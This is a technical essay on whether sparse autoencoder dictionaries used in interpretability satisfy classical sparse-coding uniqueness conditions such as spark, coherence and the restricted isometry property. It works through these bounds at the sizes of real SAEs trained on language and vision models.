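# Whether sparse autoencoder dictionaries satisfy classical sparse-uniqueness conditions

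## Sparse autoencoders, unique sparse codes and the idea of a canonical feature basis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms what a trained network computes. They hope the dictionary vectors match the separate properties of the input that the network represents.

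Signal processing researchers called this kind of decomposition sparse coding long before anyone applied it to language models, and mathematicians in that field proved conditions under which the decomposition is unique. Whether trained SAEs meet these conditions affects how much we can trust a particular dictionary. If many dictionaries fit the same activations equally well, the labels researchers attach to one of them reflect both the network and chance in training.

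### Features as directions

A layer with $n$ neurons produces $n$ numbers for each input, which together define a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) instead treats each feature of the input as a direction in activation space, so one activation carries many features at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a cat, which lies far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness" and less far along thousands of others.

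This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that "feature" is hard to define. Here, a feature is a property thought to be represented in the network, while a latent is one coordinate of the code an SAE learned, together with the corresponding dictionary vector. A latent may or may not match a feature.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. SAE research relies on something close to the strong version. If only the weak version is true, a dictionary of directions could be the only one that fits its data and still leave out part of what the network represents.

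### Superposition

An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that must let some of the directions overlap, and this is superposition. The standard toy model, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes it, squeezes a long vector of features $f$ through a narrow layer and reads it back:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b),$$

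where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ measure interference, the amount by which one active feature disturbs the readout of another.

The trained toy models arranged their features in triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. The pentagon shows how two dimensions can store five features, using unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1, its two neighbours' readouts are 0.31 and the remaining two are −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying ReLU sets the four wrong readouts to zero and shrinks the correct one to 0.69.

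If two features that are not neighbours are active, their vectors sum to one that points exactly along the vector of the feature between them. The readout for that middle feature is 0.31 even though it is off, and the readouts for the two active features are zero. So superposition needs sparsity, meaning that few features are active together.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, with enough sparsity, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, in a form that the next layer can easily access. Reading them back with a single linear map requires more width. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a map that works for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features.

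### How an SAE works

If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, one can look for those directions by seeking vectors whose sparse combinations reconstruct every activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took this approach, assuming that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown "ground truth network features" and seeking a dictionary that contains a close match for each feature.

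Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries, $z$ for its code with $m$ entries, and $D$ for the dictionary, a matrix with $m$ columns of unit length. An SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder, the right-hand one the decoder, and $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for instance, used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on 768-dimensional activations from the language model GPT-2 Small. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

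$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

a reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on codes that are not sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them.

SAEs differ mostly in their sparsifier, the function $\sigma$. Cunningham and colleagues used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes small coefficients to zero. They had to fix the length of the dictionary vectors, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the coefficients, without making anything sparser. TopK, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents is exact and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With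 ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies between inputs, so $k$ is only an average.

The SAE is trained on activations, with a loss that rewards reconstructing each one from a few dictionary elements. Nothing in this procedure refers to the network's true features, so any claim that the learned elements are the right ones requires an argument that no other dictionary could reconstruct the activations as accurately and sparsely.

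### When the dictionary is given

That argument splits into two problems of very different difficulty. The first is whether an activation has only one sparse code in a given dictionary. The second is whether, given only the activations, just one dictionary explains them sparsely. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, distinguish compressed sensing, which works with a given matrix, from dictionary learning, which has to find the matrix as well.

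For a given dictionary the central quantity is the spark, the smallest number of dictionary vectors that are linearly dependent:

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) = \min\{\|z\|_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\},$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $z$. Codes with at most $k$ nonzeros are unique whenever $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$. The proof, which Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, call "very elementary and yet quite surprising", takes two lines. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ both have at most $k$ nonzeros and $Dz = Dz'$. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzeros, fewer than the spark, so it must be zero.

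The condition is also tight. If some $2k$ or fewer vectors are linearly dependent, moving half the terms of the dependency to the other side of the equation gives two different $k$-term codes for the same point. Candès and Tao point this out in *Decoding by Linear Programming*.

A dictionary of three vectors in the plane shows all of this at once:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=(0,1),\qquad d_3=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}.$$

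The point $(1,1)$ has the two-term code $d_1+d_2$ and the one-term code $\sqrt{2}\,d_3$. No two of the vectors are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and uniqueness is guaranteed only for $k=1$. At $k=2$, even the sparsest code may not be unique. The point $(2,1)$ equals both $2d_1+d_2$ and $d_1+\sqrt{2}\,d_3$, and it has no one-term code.

For $(1,1)$, both a count of nonzeros and an L1 penalty break the tie in favour of $d_3$ (the L1 norm is 1.41 using $d_3$ and 2 using $d_1$ and $d_2$). But if the network had added $d_1$ and $d_2$, the sparser code would be wrong.

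SAEs depart from the classical setting because ReLU and TopK codes usually have no negative entries. A dictionary that contains both $d$ and $-d$ has spark 2 and fails the spark condition even at $k=1$, although its non-negative one-term codes are still unique. The spark condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary for SAE codes to be unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain near-opposite pairs.

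Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes in the SAE setting, so in practice people fall back on substitutes. The cheapest is coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different dictionary vectors:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i\neq j} |\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|.$$

Take any $p$ unit vectors. If $(p-1)\mu < 1$, each vector's overlaps with all the others add up to less than its own squared length, which is enough to make the $p$ vectors independent. Setting $p=2k$ gives the usual test: codes with $k$ nonzeros are unique if

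$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Two active latents require every cosine to stay below 1/3, and ten require 1/19. In the plane example $\mu$ is 0.71, which passes for $k=1$ and fails for $k=2$, in agreement with the spark. (Makhzani and Frey quote the bound as $k \le 1+1/\mu$, without the factor of one half. That version would admit $k=2$ in the plane, where the point $(2,1)$ refutes it.)

Coherence is generally a much cruder test of uniqueness than spark. It depends only on the most closely aligned pair of latents, so one near-duplicate among thousands removes the guarantee for every $k$ above 1, even on inputs that never use that pair. Failing the coherence test is therefore only weak evidence of non-uniqueness, although passing it would prove uniqueness.

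The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at groups of vectors instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at sparsity $s$ with constant $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ nonzeros. In words, any few dictionary vectors behave almost as if they were perpendicular. (Bruckstein and colleagues put the bounds on singular values and not on squared lengths, so their constants are not directly comparable.) If $\delta<1$ at $s=2k$, then $k$-term codes are unique, by the same subtraction as before. In the plane, $\delta$ is 0.71 for pairs and reaches 1 for all three vectors together.

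RIP also guarantees stability, which spark does not. If two $k$-term codes both reconstruct $x$ to within an error $\epsilon$, they differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so this is the kind of guarantee that would matter in practice. But verifying RIP exactly requires checking every combination of $s$ latents, which is infeasible for a large dictionary.

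All of these results concern the best sparse code for a dictionary. An SAE does not search for it; the encoder produces a code in one pass, and the difference between the two is the encoder gap. Makhzani and Frey give a condition under which one pass does find the right latents. If the true coefficients are positive and run from $z_1$ (largest) down to $z_k$ (smallest), then picking the $k$ largest entries of $D^{\top}x$ succeeds when

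$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}.$$

With equal coefficients, this condition is slightly stricter than the uniqueness bound. If the largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, it is ten times stricter than that. They then infer that a converged autoencoder must have a sufficiently incoherent dictionary. This does not follow, because the theorem shows that low coherence is sufficient for success, not that it is necessary.

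### When only the activations are given

With the dictionary unknown, some ambiguity is unavoidable. One can reorder the dictionary vectors and reorder the code to match, or double a vector and halve its coefficient, and every reconstruction stays the same. For any permutation matrix $P$ and invertible diagonal matrix $S$,

$$Dz = (D S^{-1}P^{\top})(P S z).$$

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its vectors. In SAEs with unit-length vectors and non-negative codes, the scale is fixed, so only the order can vary.

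The spark condition that makes codes unique is also the main condition for making the dictionary unique. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the true dictionary has spark above $2k$ and the data contain enough varied $k$-term combinations, then any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with $k$-term codes is the true one with its elements reordered and rescaled. The other dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself.

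Their argument is easy to follow for $k=1$. Suppose the data contain each true vector once. A second dictionary with one-term codes must then contain a vector parallel to each true vector. Two true vectors cannot share the same match, because they would then be parallel to each other, which a spark above 2 rules out, so the match is one-to-one. For larger $k$, the proof compares the subspaces that groups of $k$ vectors span, and it requires enough samples from every group to determine each subspace.

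The requirement that the samples cover every group of $k$ active latents is the hardest to meet. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ such groups, and the theorem uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples, which is 940,800 for a toy dictionary of 16 vectors with three active. A version with randomly drawn coefficients needs only $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, or 2,240 for the same dictionary. These numbers are sufficient, and far fewer samples may be enough, but they grow very quickly with $m$ and $k$, and there is no reason to expect real text to contain every combination.

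*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) relaxes the other strong assumption, exact reconstruction. It shows that, under a spark condition and with sufficiently diverse codes, any dictionary that fits noisy data sparsely is close to the original. Part of the result still holds when the alternative dictionary has more columns than the original.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

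Researchers use "identifiable" in two senses for SAEs. Nelson and colleagues call SAEs identifiable if two of them, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The word can also mean that an SAE recovers the features that generated the activations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure both with one formula. Given two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ of equal size $m$, find the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of their vectors that makes the average cosine as large as possible:

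$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|}.$$

PW-MCC is the matched cosine similarity between the dictionaries from two training runs. The same similarity between a learned dictionary and the true one measures how well training recovers the true features, but it can be computed only on synthetic data, because a language model's true features are unknown.

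If two runs give clearly different dictionaries, at least one has failed to recover the true features, so Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovery. But runs can also agree without recovering those features. Suppose a network has the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but they are always active together and equally strongly in the data. Every SAE with $k=1$ will learn $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the runs will agree perfectly, but this vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either feature.

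### The canonical feature basis

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, meaning that no variant would do as well; complete, so that no feature is missing; and atomic, so that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their name for the goal is "canonical units of analysis", and a canonical feature basis is the same idea applied to features. ("Basis" is loose here, since in superposition the vectors outnumber the dimensions and cannot be independent.)

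Interpretability researchers wanted a canonical feature basis because reverse engineering a model requires breaking it into parts, and the first candidates, neurons and attention heads, turned out to mix unrelated concepts. SAE latents were much easier to interpret, and some early work conjectured that a large enough dictionary would recover a set of "true features". Song and colleagues point out that if each training run gives different latents, researchers must redo the slow work of labelling them every time and cannot easily replicate each other's findings. Methods that steer a model or remove a behaviour by editing particular latents also depend on those latents being well defined.

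The classical theorems cover only one of the three requirements. They give conditions under which the solution is unique for a fixed dictionary size $m$ and sparsity $k$. A dictionary of 1,000 latents and one of 30,000 could each be the only solution at its own size yet have few vectors in common, and the theorems would provide no basis for calling either one canonical.

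## The classical bounds at the sizes of real sparse autoencoders

The uniqueness conditions involve the dimension $n$ of the activations, the number $m$ of latents and the number $k$ of latents active at once. These sizes alone can rule out the coherence condition. With enough unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, some pair must be close together, so a large enough dictionary fails the condition however it is trained.

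### The lowest possible coherence

The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions can have:

$$\mu(D)\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

The proof uses the matrix $G=D^{\top}D$, whose entries are the cosines between pairs of vectors. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $m$, and at most $n$ of them are nonzero because the vectors lie in $n$ dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least $m^2/n$, the value reached when $n$ eigenvalues all equal $m/n$. This sum is also the sum of all squared entries of $G$. Subtracting the $m$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by the $m(m-1)$ other entries gives an average squared cosine of at least $(m-n)/(n(m-1))$, and the largest squared cosine is at least the average.

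Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$ on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. A dictionary of this size has a coherence $\mu$ of at least $\sqrt{3328/3144960}=0.0325$. Even if it reached that bound, the coherence test, $\mu<1/(2k-1)$, would give a guarantee only up to $k=15$. At $k=40$ the test requires a coherence below 0.0127, which no dictionary of this size can have.

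Four other SAEs range from 4,096 to 131,072 latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 latents and $k=64$ on GPT-2. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) used 4,096 latents and $k=80$ on both Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the largest, with 131,072 latents, on Llama 3 8B, but they don't give its $k$.

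| Model | $n$ | $m$ | Lowest possible coherence | Largest $k$ that coherence can guarantee | Largest $k$ for generic spark | $k$ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 | 384 | 40 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0352 | 14 | 384 | 64 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 | 1,152 | 80 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,096 | 0.0413 | 12 | 256 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.0154 | 33 | 2,048 | not given |

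In all four SAEs with a known $k$, $k$ is at least twice the coherence limit. The size of the dictionary hardly matters once it is several times the dimension, because the Welch bound levels off at $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the limit on $k$ at $(1+\sqrt{n})/2$. Enlarging the GPT-2 dictionary from 16,384 to 98,304 latents leaves the limit at 14. With 768 dimensions and $k=40$, a dictionary can pass the test only if it has at most 875 latents, barely more than the number of dimensions.

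These limits are also best cases, because a dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if every pair of vectors has the same absolute cosine. For 4,096 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness only up to $k=3$. Trained dictionaries contain near-opposite pairs, which can raise the largest absolute cosine and lower this limit further.

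### Different versions of the inequality

Wang and colleagues give the coherence condition as $\mu(k-1)<1$ (they write $m$ for the sparsity), which allows about twice as many active latents as the stricter condition $\mu(2k-1)<1$. Their version guarantees that any $k$ dictionary vectors are independent, so the coefficients are unique once we know which latents are active. But two codes with different active latents can involve $2k$ vectors, so a proof of uniqueness needs the stricter condition. Makhzani and Frey quote essentially the same looser version, and the earlier example of three vectors in the plane refutes it.

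The choice of formula does not change the outcome for the SAEs in the table. The looser version would raise the first four limits to 31, 29, 73 and 25, all still below the $k$ the researchers used.

Sun and Huang (2025) make a similar slip with spark in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, where they summarise the classical condition as a spark of at least $2k$. The spark must be greater than $2k$, because a dependency among exactly $2k$ vectors allows two $k$-sparse codes for the same point.

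One might hope to save the coherence test by sharpening it. The usual version multiplies the single largest cosine by $2k-1$, as if every pair were equally bad. The Babel function, which Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) use in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, adds up actual cosines instead:

$$\mu_s(D)=\max_{|\Lambda|=s}\;\max_{i\notin\Lambda}\;\sum_{j\in\Lambda}|\langle d_i,d_j\rangle|.$$

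If $\mu_{2k-1}(D)<1$, any $2k$ vectors are independent and $k$-term codes are unique.

No dictionary of 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions can pass the sharper test at $k=40$ either. By the calculation behind the Welch bound, at least one of the vectors has squared cosines with the others that add up to $m/n-1=4.33$ or more. If that vector's 79 largest cosines added up to less than 1, as the test requires, their squares would also add up to less than 1. Each of the other 4,016 cosines would be below 1/79, so all the squares together would add up to less than 1.65, which contradicts the 4.33.

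Vainsencher and colleagues prove that random dictionaries have a low Babel function in high enough dimensions. But for 4,096 vectors in 768 dimensions, their upper bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1 even at $s=1$, so the theorem gives no guarantee at this size.

### Generic spark

The spark condition leads to almost the opposite conclusion. Any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent. If the dictionary's vectors are in general position, no smaller set is dependent, so the spark is $n+1$ and the condition $\mathrm{spark}(D)>2k$ holds for every $k$ up to $n/2$. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* proves that almost every dictionary with $n\ge 2k$ satisfies the condition, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all dictionaries. By this criterion, the Pythia-160M SAE could have up to 384 active latents instead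 of 40.

But a single pair of exactly opposite vectors removes this guarantee, because it lowers the spark to 2. Requiring non-negative codes does not fully solve the problem, since adding the same amount to both of the pair's latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so codes with up to two active latents are already ambiguous. Rotating one of the two vectors by a hundredth of a degree can raise the spark back to 769, although the dictionary is practically unchanged.

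Reconstruction error makes this jump meaningless. If two unit-length dictionary vectors have a cosine of −0.999, they are independent and so don't lower the spark, but giving both a coefficient of 1 changes the reconstruction by only 0.045. Nelson and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.166 for their TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1, so a typical reconstruction is off by about 0.41. Giving both latents a coefficient of 9 would change the reconstruction by slightly less than that.

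Spark depends only on which combinations of vectors cancel exactly. When the reconstruction is approximate, we need to know how close a combination of $2k$ vectors can come to cancelling, and a spark of 769 sets no limit on how close.

### The restricted isometry property

RIP provides the missing lower limit. It is weaker than the coherence condition and stronger than the spark condition. A dictionary that passes the coherence test has RIP at sparsity $2k$ with $\delta\le(2k-1)\mu<1$, and RIP with $\delta<1$ at that sparsity implies a spark above $2k$.

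It also scales much better than coherence. Hillar and Sommer quote the standard result from compressed sensing, that one can recover sparse codes under mild conditions if

$$n\ge C\,k\log(m/k)$$

for some constant $C$, and random dictionaries of such sizes can have RIP. The permitted $k$ therefore grows almost in proportion to $n$, where the coherence limit grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Whether real SAEs are inside the limit depends on the constant. The Pythia-160M sizes satisfy the inequality if $C$ is at most 4.1, the GPT-2 sizes only if it is at most 2.2, and the Pythia-70M sizes only if it is at most 1.6.

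For a random dictionary of 4,096 Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, one can estimate the guarantee by applying the usual concentration bound to every group of $2k$ vectors at once. Up to $k=8$, it is nearly certain that no group shrinks a code to less than 0.3 of its length. Beyond $k=20$, the bound gives no guarantee. The same kind of dictionary typically passes the coherence test up to $k=3$ and the spark test up to $k=384$.

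This estimate has to cover the worst of about $10^{170}$ groups of 80 vectors. A typical group distorts length much less. For a code of length 1 on 80 random vectors, the squared length of the reconstruction usually stays between 0.46 and 1.75. The worst groups may not matter if the network never uses them.

Nelson and colleagues build on this idea with an approximate RIP. They draw two codes independently from those the encoder produces, take the union of their active latents, and require near-isometry only on such unions. Unlike full RIP, this condition can be estimated from samples. But it covers only the groups of latents the encoder uses, so for a given dictionary it does not rule out a second code on latents that the encoder never activates together.

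Even with ideal conditioning ($\delta=0$), the stability bound allows two codes for the same activation of length 1 to differ by about 0.8 when the reconstruction error is 0.41, a current level. A proof of approximate uniqueness for these SAEs would therefore need much lower reconstruction error as well as a better-conditioned dictionary.

### What a failed test implies

Coherence and RIP are sufficient conditions, so a dictionary can fail them and still have unique codes. For example, the synthetic setting of Song and colleagues has 16 random vectors in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. The Welch bound is 0.26, which limits the coherence guarantee to $k=2$, so every dictionary of that size fails the coherence test at $k=3$. But random vectors in 8 dimensions have spark 9 with probability one, so their three-term codes are unique.

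The spark condition is both necessary and sufficient for *all* $k$-term codes to be unique, so if a dictionary fails it, some point has two codes. The dictionary can still be identifiable, though, if the data never contains such a point. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* gives an example with $k=2$, using the five coordinate vectors $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and $v=e_1+e_3+e_5$. The vectors $v$, $e_1$, $e_3$ and $e_5$ are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and the condition fails. For instance, the point $v-e_1$ can also be written as $e_3+e_5$. But if the six vectors are placed in a ring in the order $e_1,\dots,e_5,v$ and only neighbours are ever active together, no two of the permitted pairs contain all four dependent vectors between them, and enough data of this kind determines the dictionary.

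The coherence column shows only that the coherence theorem can't be used to establish that the dictionaries of the SAEs in the table are unique. Proving that one of these dictionaries is not unique requires producing a second one that performs equally well.

### How many samples the theorems ask for

Uniqueness of the dictionary also depends on the data. Song and colleagues carry the count of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ samples from Hillar and Sommer over to TopK SAEs. (Their version adds the requirement that the rival dictionary satisfy the spark condition too.)

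With $m=4{,}096$ latents and $k=40$, there are about $3.2\times10^{96}$ possible groups of active latents, and the theorem requires about $4\times10^{194}$ samples. The version with random coefficients requires $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, or $1.3\times10^{98}$. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, about $5\times10^8$, and no conceivable dataset would be large enough to meet either requirement.

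Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments that succeeded with fewer samples than these sufficient counts, and the number of samples necessary is still an open problem. Counting equations and unknowns gives a lower limit. Each activation gives 768 equations and adds 40 unknown coefficients, and each of the 4,096 unit vectors has 767 free parameters. At least 4,316 samples are therefore necessary, even if we know which latents are active in each one. For exact data, the number required is between a few thousand and $10^{98}$.

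The enormous numbers come from a worst case in the proof. To determine the subspace spanned by a true group of $k$ vectors, the proof requires $k$ samples from that group that the alternative dictionary also encodes with a single group of its own. The alternative dictionary has $\binom{m}{k}$ groups, so $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples could be split among them with only $k-1$ in each. One more sample guarantees that at least $k$ samples share a group.

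*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* relaxes a different requirement, that every true group be observed. The observed groups suffice if each latent is the only one common to all the observed groups that contain it, and if every latent appears in the same number of groups. For example, if the 4,096 latents are arranged in a ring, the observed groups can be just the runs of 40 neighbours, so 4,096 groups are needed instead of $10^{96}$. Each group still needs more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ samples, which makes about $5\times10^{101}$ in total.

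The total becomes practical only if the rival codes also use a limited number of groups. If they use $Q$ groups, the same argument needs just over $(k-1)Q$ samples per true group. With 512 million tokens spread evenly over the ring, each true group would get 125,000 samples, so $Q$ could be as large as about 3,200. I don't expect real SAE codes to stay within that limit, since a TopK SAE can activate a different set of 40 latents for nearly every token.

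Sun and Huang get a realistic sample count by changing the criterion. They look for an exact factorisation of the data that minimises a weighted sum of L1 norms of the codes plus the logarithm of the dictionary's volume. They prove that, for randomly generated sparse codes, on the order of $(m^2/n)\log(m^2/n)$ samples are enough to identify the dictionary. With $m = 4{,}096$ latents and $n = 768$ dimensions, that expression is about 218,000.

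The expression leaves out a constant that depends on sparsity, and for SAEs this constant is large. With $N$ samples, their explicit bound on the probability of failure is

$$4\exp\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\log\frac{m^2}{n}-\frac{N k^2 n}{m^3}\right).$$

At $k=40$ this falls below 1 only when $N$ exceeds about 1.1 billion, roughly twice the 512 million tokens. That is still almost 90 orders of magnitude smaller than $10^{98}$. But SAEs are trained on a different loss and do not reconstruct their inputs exactly, and the theorem assumes that every set of $k$ latents is equally likely to be active. The theorem also describes the global minimum, which no known algorithm is certain to find.

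Good reconstruction is a more modest goal and needs much less data. Vainsencher and colleagues bound how much worse a dictionary can do on new samples than on the samples used to learn it, assuming the best available codes in both cases. For activations of length 1 and codes with an L1 norm of at most 10, 512 million independent samples keep the difference in average error below about 0.21 with high probability. The bound holds for all dictionaries of the given size at once, so quite different dictionaries can satisfy it on the same data.

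## Coherence and activation density measured in trained dictionaries

The limits in the previous section depend only on a dictionary's size. A trained dictionary can be far worse than the best one of its size, depending on the directions it learned. Several groups have measured the angles between those directions.

### Pairwise cosines

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots the inner products between all pairs of dictionary vectors for SAEs trained on the final layer of four vision models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT). Each dictionary had 25 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and $k$ was 5. For standard SAEs, such as ReLU and TopK, the histogram has a sharp peak at zero.

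The paper attributes the peak at zero to the one-pass encoder, which works better when latents do not overlap. But the cosines between random vectors also peak at zero. In 768 dimensions they have a standard deviation of 0.036, so 95% of pairs fall within about 0.07 of zero. The peak alone is therefore not evidence that training made the dictionary incoherent.

The uniqueness theorem uses coherence, the maximum absolute cosine over all pairs of latents, which can't be read from the average or the histogram. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has 8.4 million pairs. If 100 of those pairs were exact duplicates, the coherence would be 1, but the average absolute cosine would rise by only about 0.00001 and the histogram would look the same.

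A toy example in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that low average coherence does not guarantee unique sparse codes. The paper defines coherence as the mean squared cosine and compares three dictionaries of 12 vectors in 8 dimensions. Coherence is 0.138 for random vectors, 0.855 for near-copies of one direction, and 0.071 for a specially constructed dictionary, not far above the minimum of 0.045. The constructed dictionary consists of the eight coordinate vectors and four more, each in the plane of two neighbouring coordinate vectors. Each added vector is linearly dependent on those two, so the spark is 3 and codes are unique only for $k=1$. The largest cosine in this dictionary is 0.95. The random dictionary has almost twice the average coherence, but its spark is 9 and its codes are unique up to $k=4$.

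So the average can rank dictionaries in the wrong order for uniqueness, whatever its value for other purposes, such as choosing $k$.

### Summed overlap and matching pursuit

The Babel function is more informative than the coherence. It sums each latent's overlaps with its $r$ closest other latents and takes the largest sum across the dictionary. At $r=1$ it equals the coherence. At larger $r$ it can reveal a latent that resembles no other single latent but could nearly be replaced by a combination of several.

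*From Flat to Hierarchical* uses it to compare standard SAEs with an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. Matching pursuit picks the latent with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

The earlier dictionary of three vectors in the plane shows the difference. Take $x=(2,1)$ and an encoder whose weights equal the dictionary vectors. The inner products with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 2, 1 and 2.12. TopK with $k=2$ keeps $d_3$ and $d_1$ at these values and reconstructs $(3.5, 1.5)$, because it counts the overlap between the two vectors twice. Matching pursuit also starts with $d_3$, but then works on the remainder $(0.5,-0.5)$ and gives $d_1$ a coefficient of only 0.5. It reconstructs $(2, 1.5)$, which is much closer, though still not one of the two exact two-term codes. (A trained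 encoder can learn different weights to reduce the double counting, but one set of weights has to serve every combination of latents.)

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. If a second latent has a cosine of 0.99 with the first, its inner product with the remainder is at most 14% of the remainder's length, so the algorithm will rarely choose it next. Near-duplicates can stay in the dictionary because they seldom appear in the same code.

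The measurements fit this account. On the vision models, the matching-pursuit dictionaries had higher Babel values than the standard ones over the whole dictionary, but lower values among latents that were active together. The same pattern appeared in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a dictionary four times as wide as the activations and $k=100$. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also found this pattern on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 latents and $k=10$. Among the one-pass SAEs in that experiment, ReLU had the most overlap and TopK the least, both over the whole dictionary and among active latents.

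Low overlap among active latents makes the coefficients of a given active set well determined, but a different set could still encode the same input almost as well. A dictionary with many near-duplicates has many such alternatives, and matching pursuit selects one by a fixed rule.

These comparisons rank the SAEs but don't test any of them against the uniqueness threshold. The TinyStories SAEs fail the spark condition at $k=100$, because a standard four-layer transformer with about a million parameters has at most around 145 dimensions, so any 200 dictionary vectors are linearly dependent. For the vision SAEs at $k=5$, the coherence test requires every cosine to be below 0.11. A dictionary of 19,200 latents in 768 dimensions could in principle meet that, but the largest cosine among that many random vectors is typically about 0.21, so training would have to produce a dictionary much less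 coherent than a random one.

### Near-opposite pairs

One kind of overlap comes from the SAE's design. Suppose a network represents a quantity that can be positive or negative along a single direction $d$. A signed code needs only one latent for it, but ReLU and TopK codes have no negative entries, so the SAE needs two, one near $d$ and one near $-d$.

A dictionary with two latents whose vectors are close to $d$ and $-d$ fails the coherence test for every $k$ above 1. The resulting ambiguity is mostly harmless, because it arises only when a code uses both latents at once. An activation along $d$ has a positive inner product with one latent and a negative one with the other, so an encoder with weights close to the dictionary vectors will normally activate only one.

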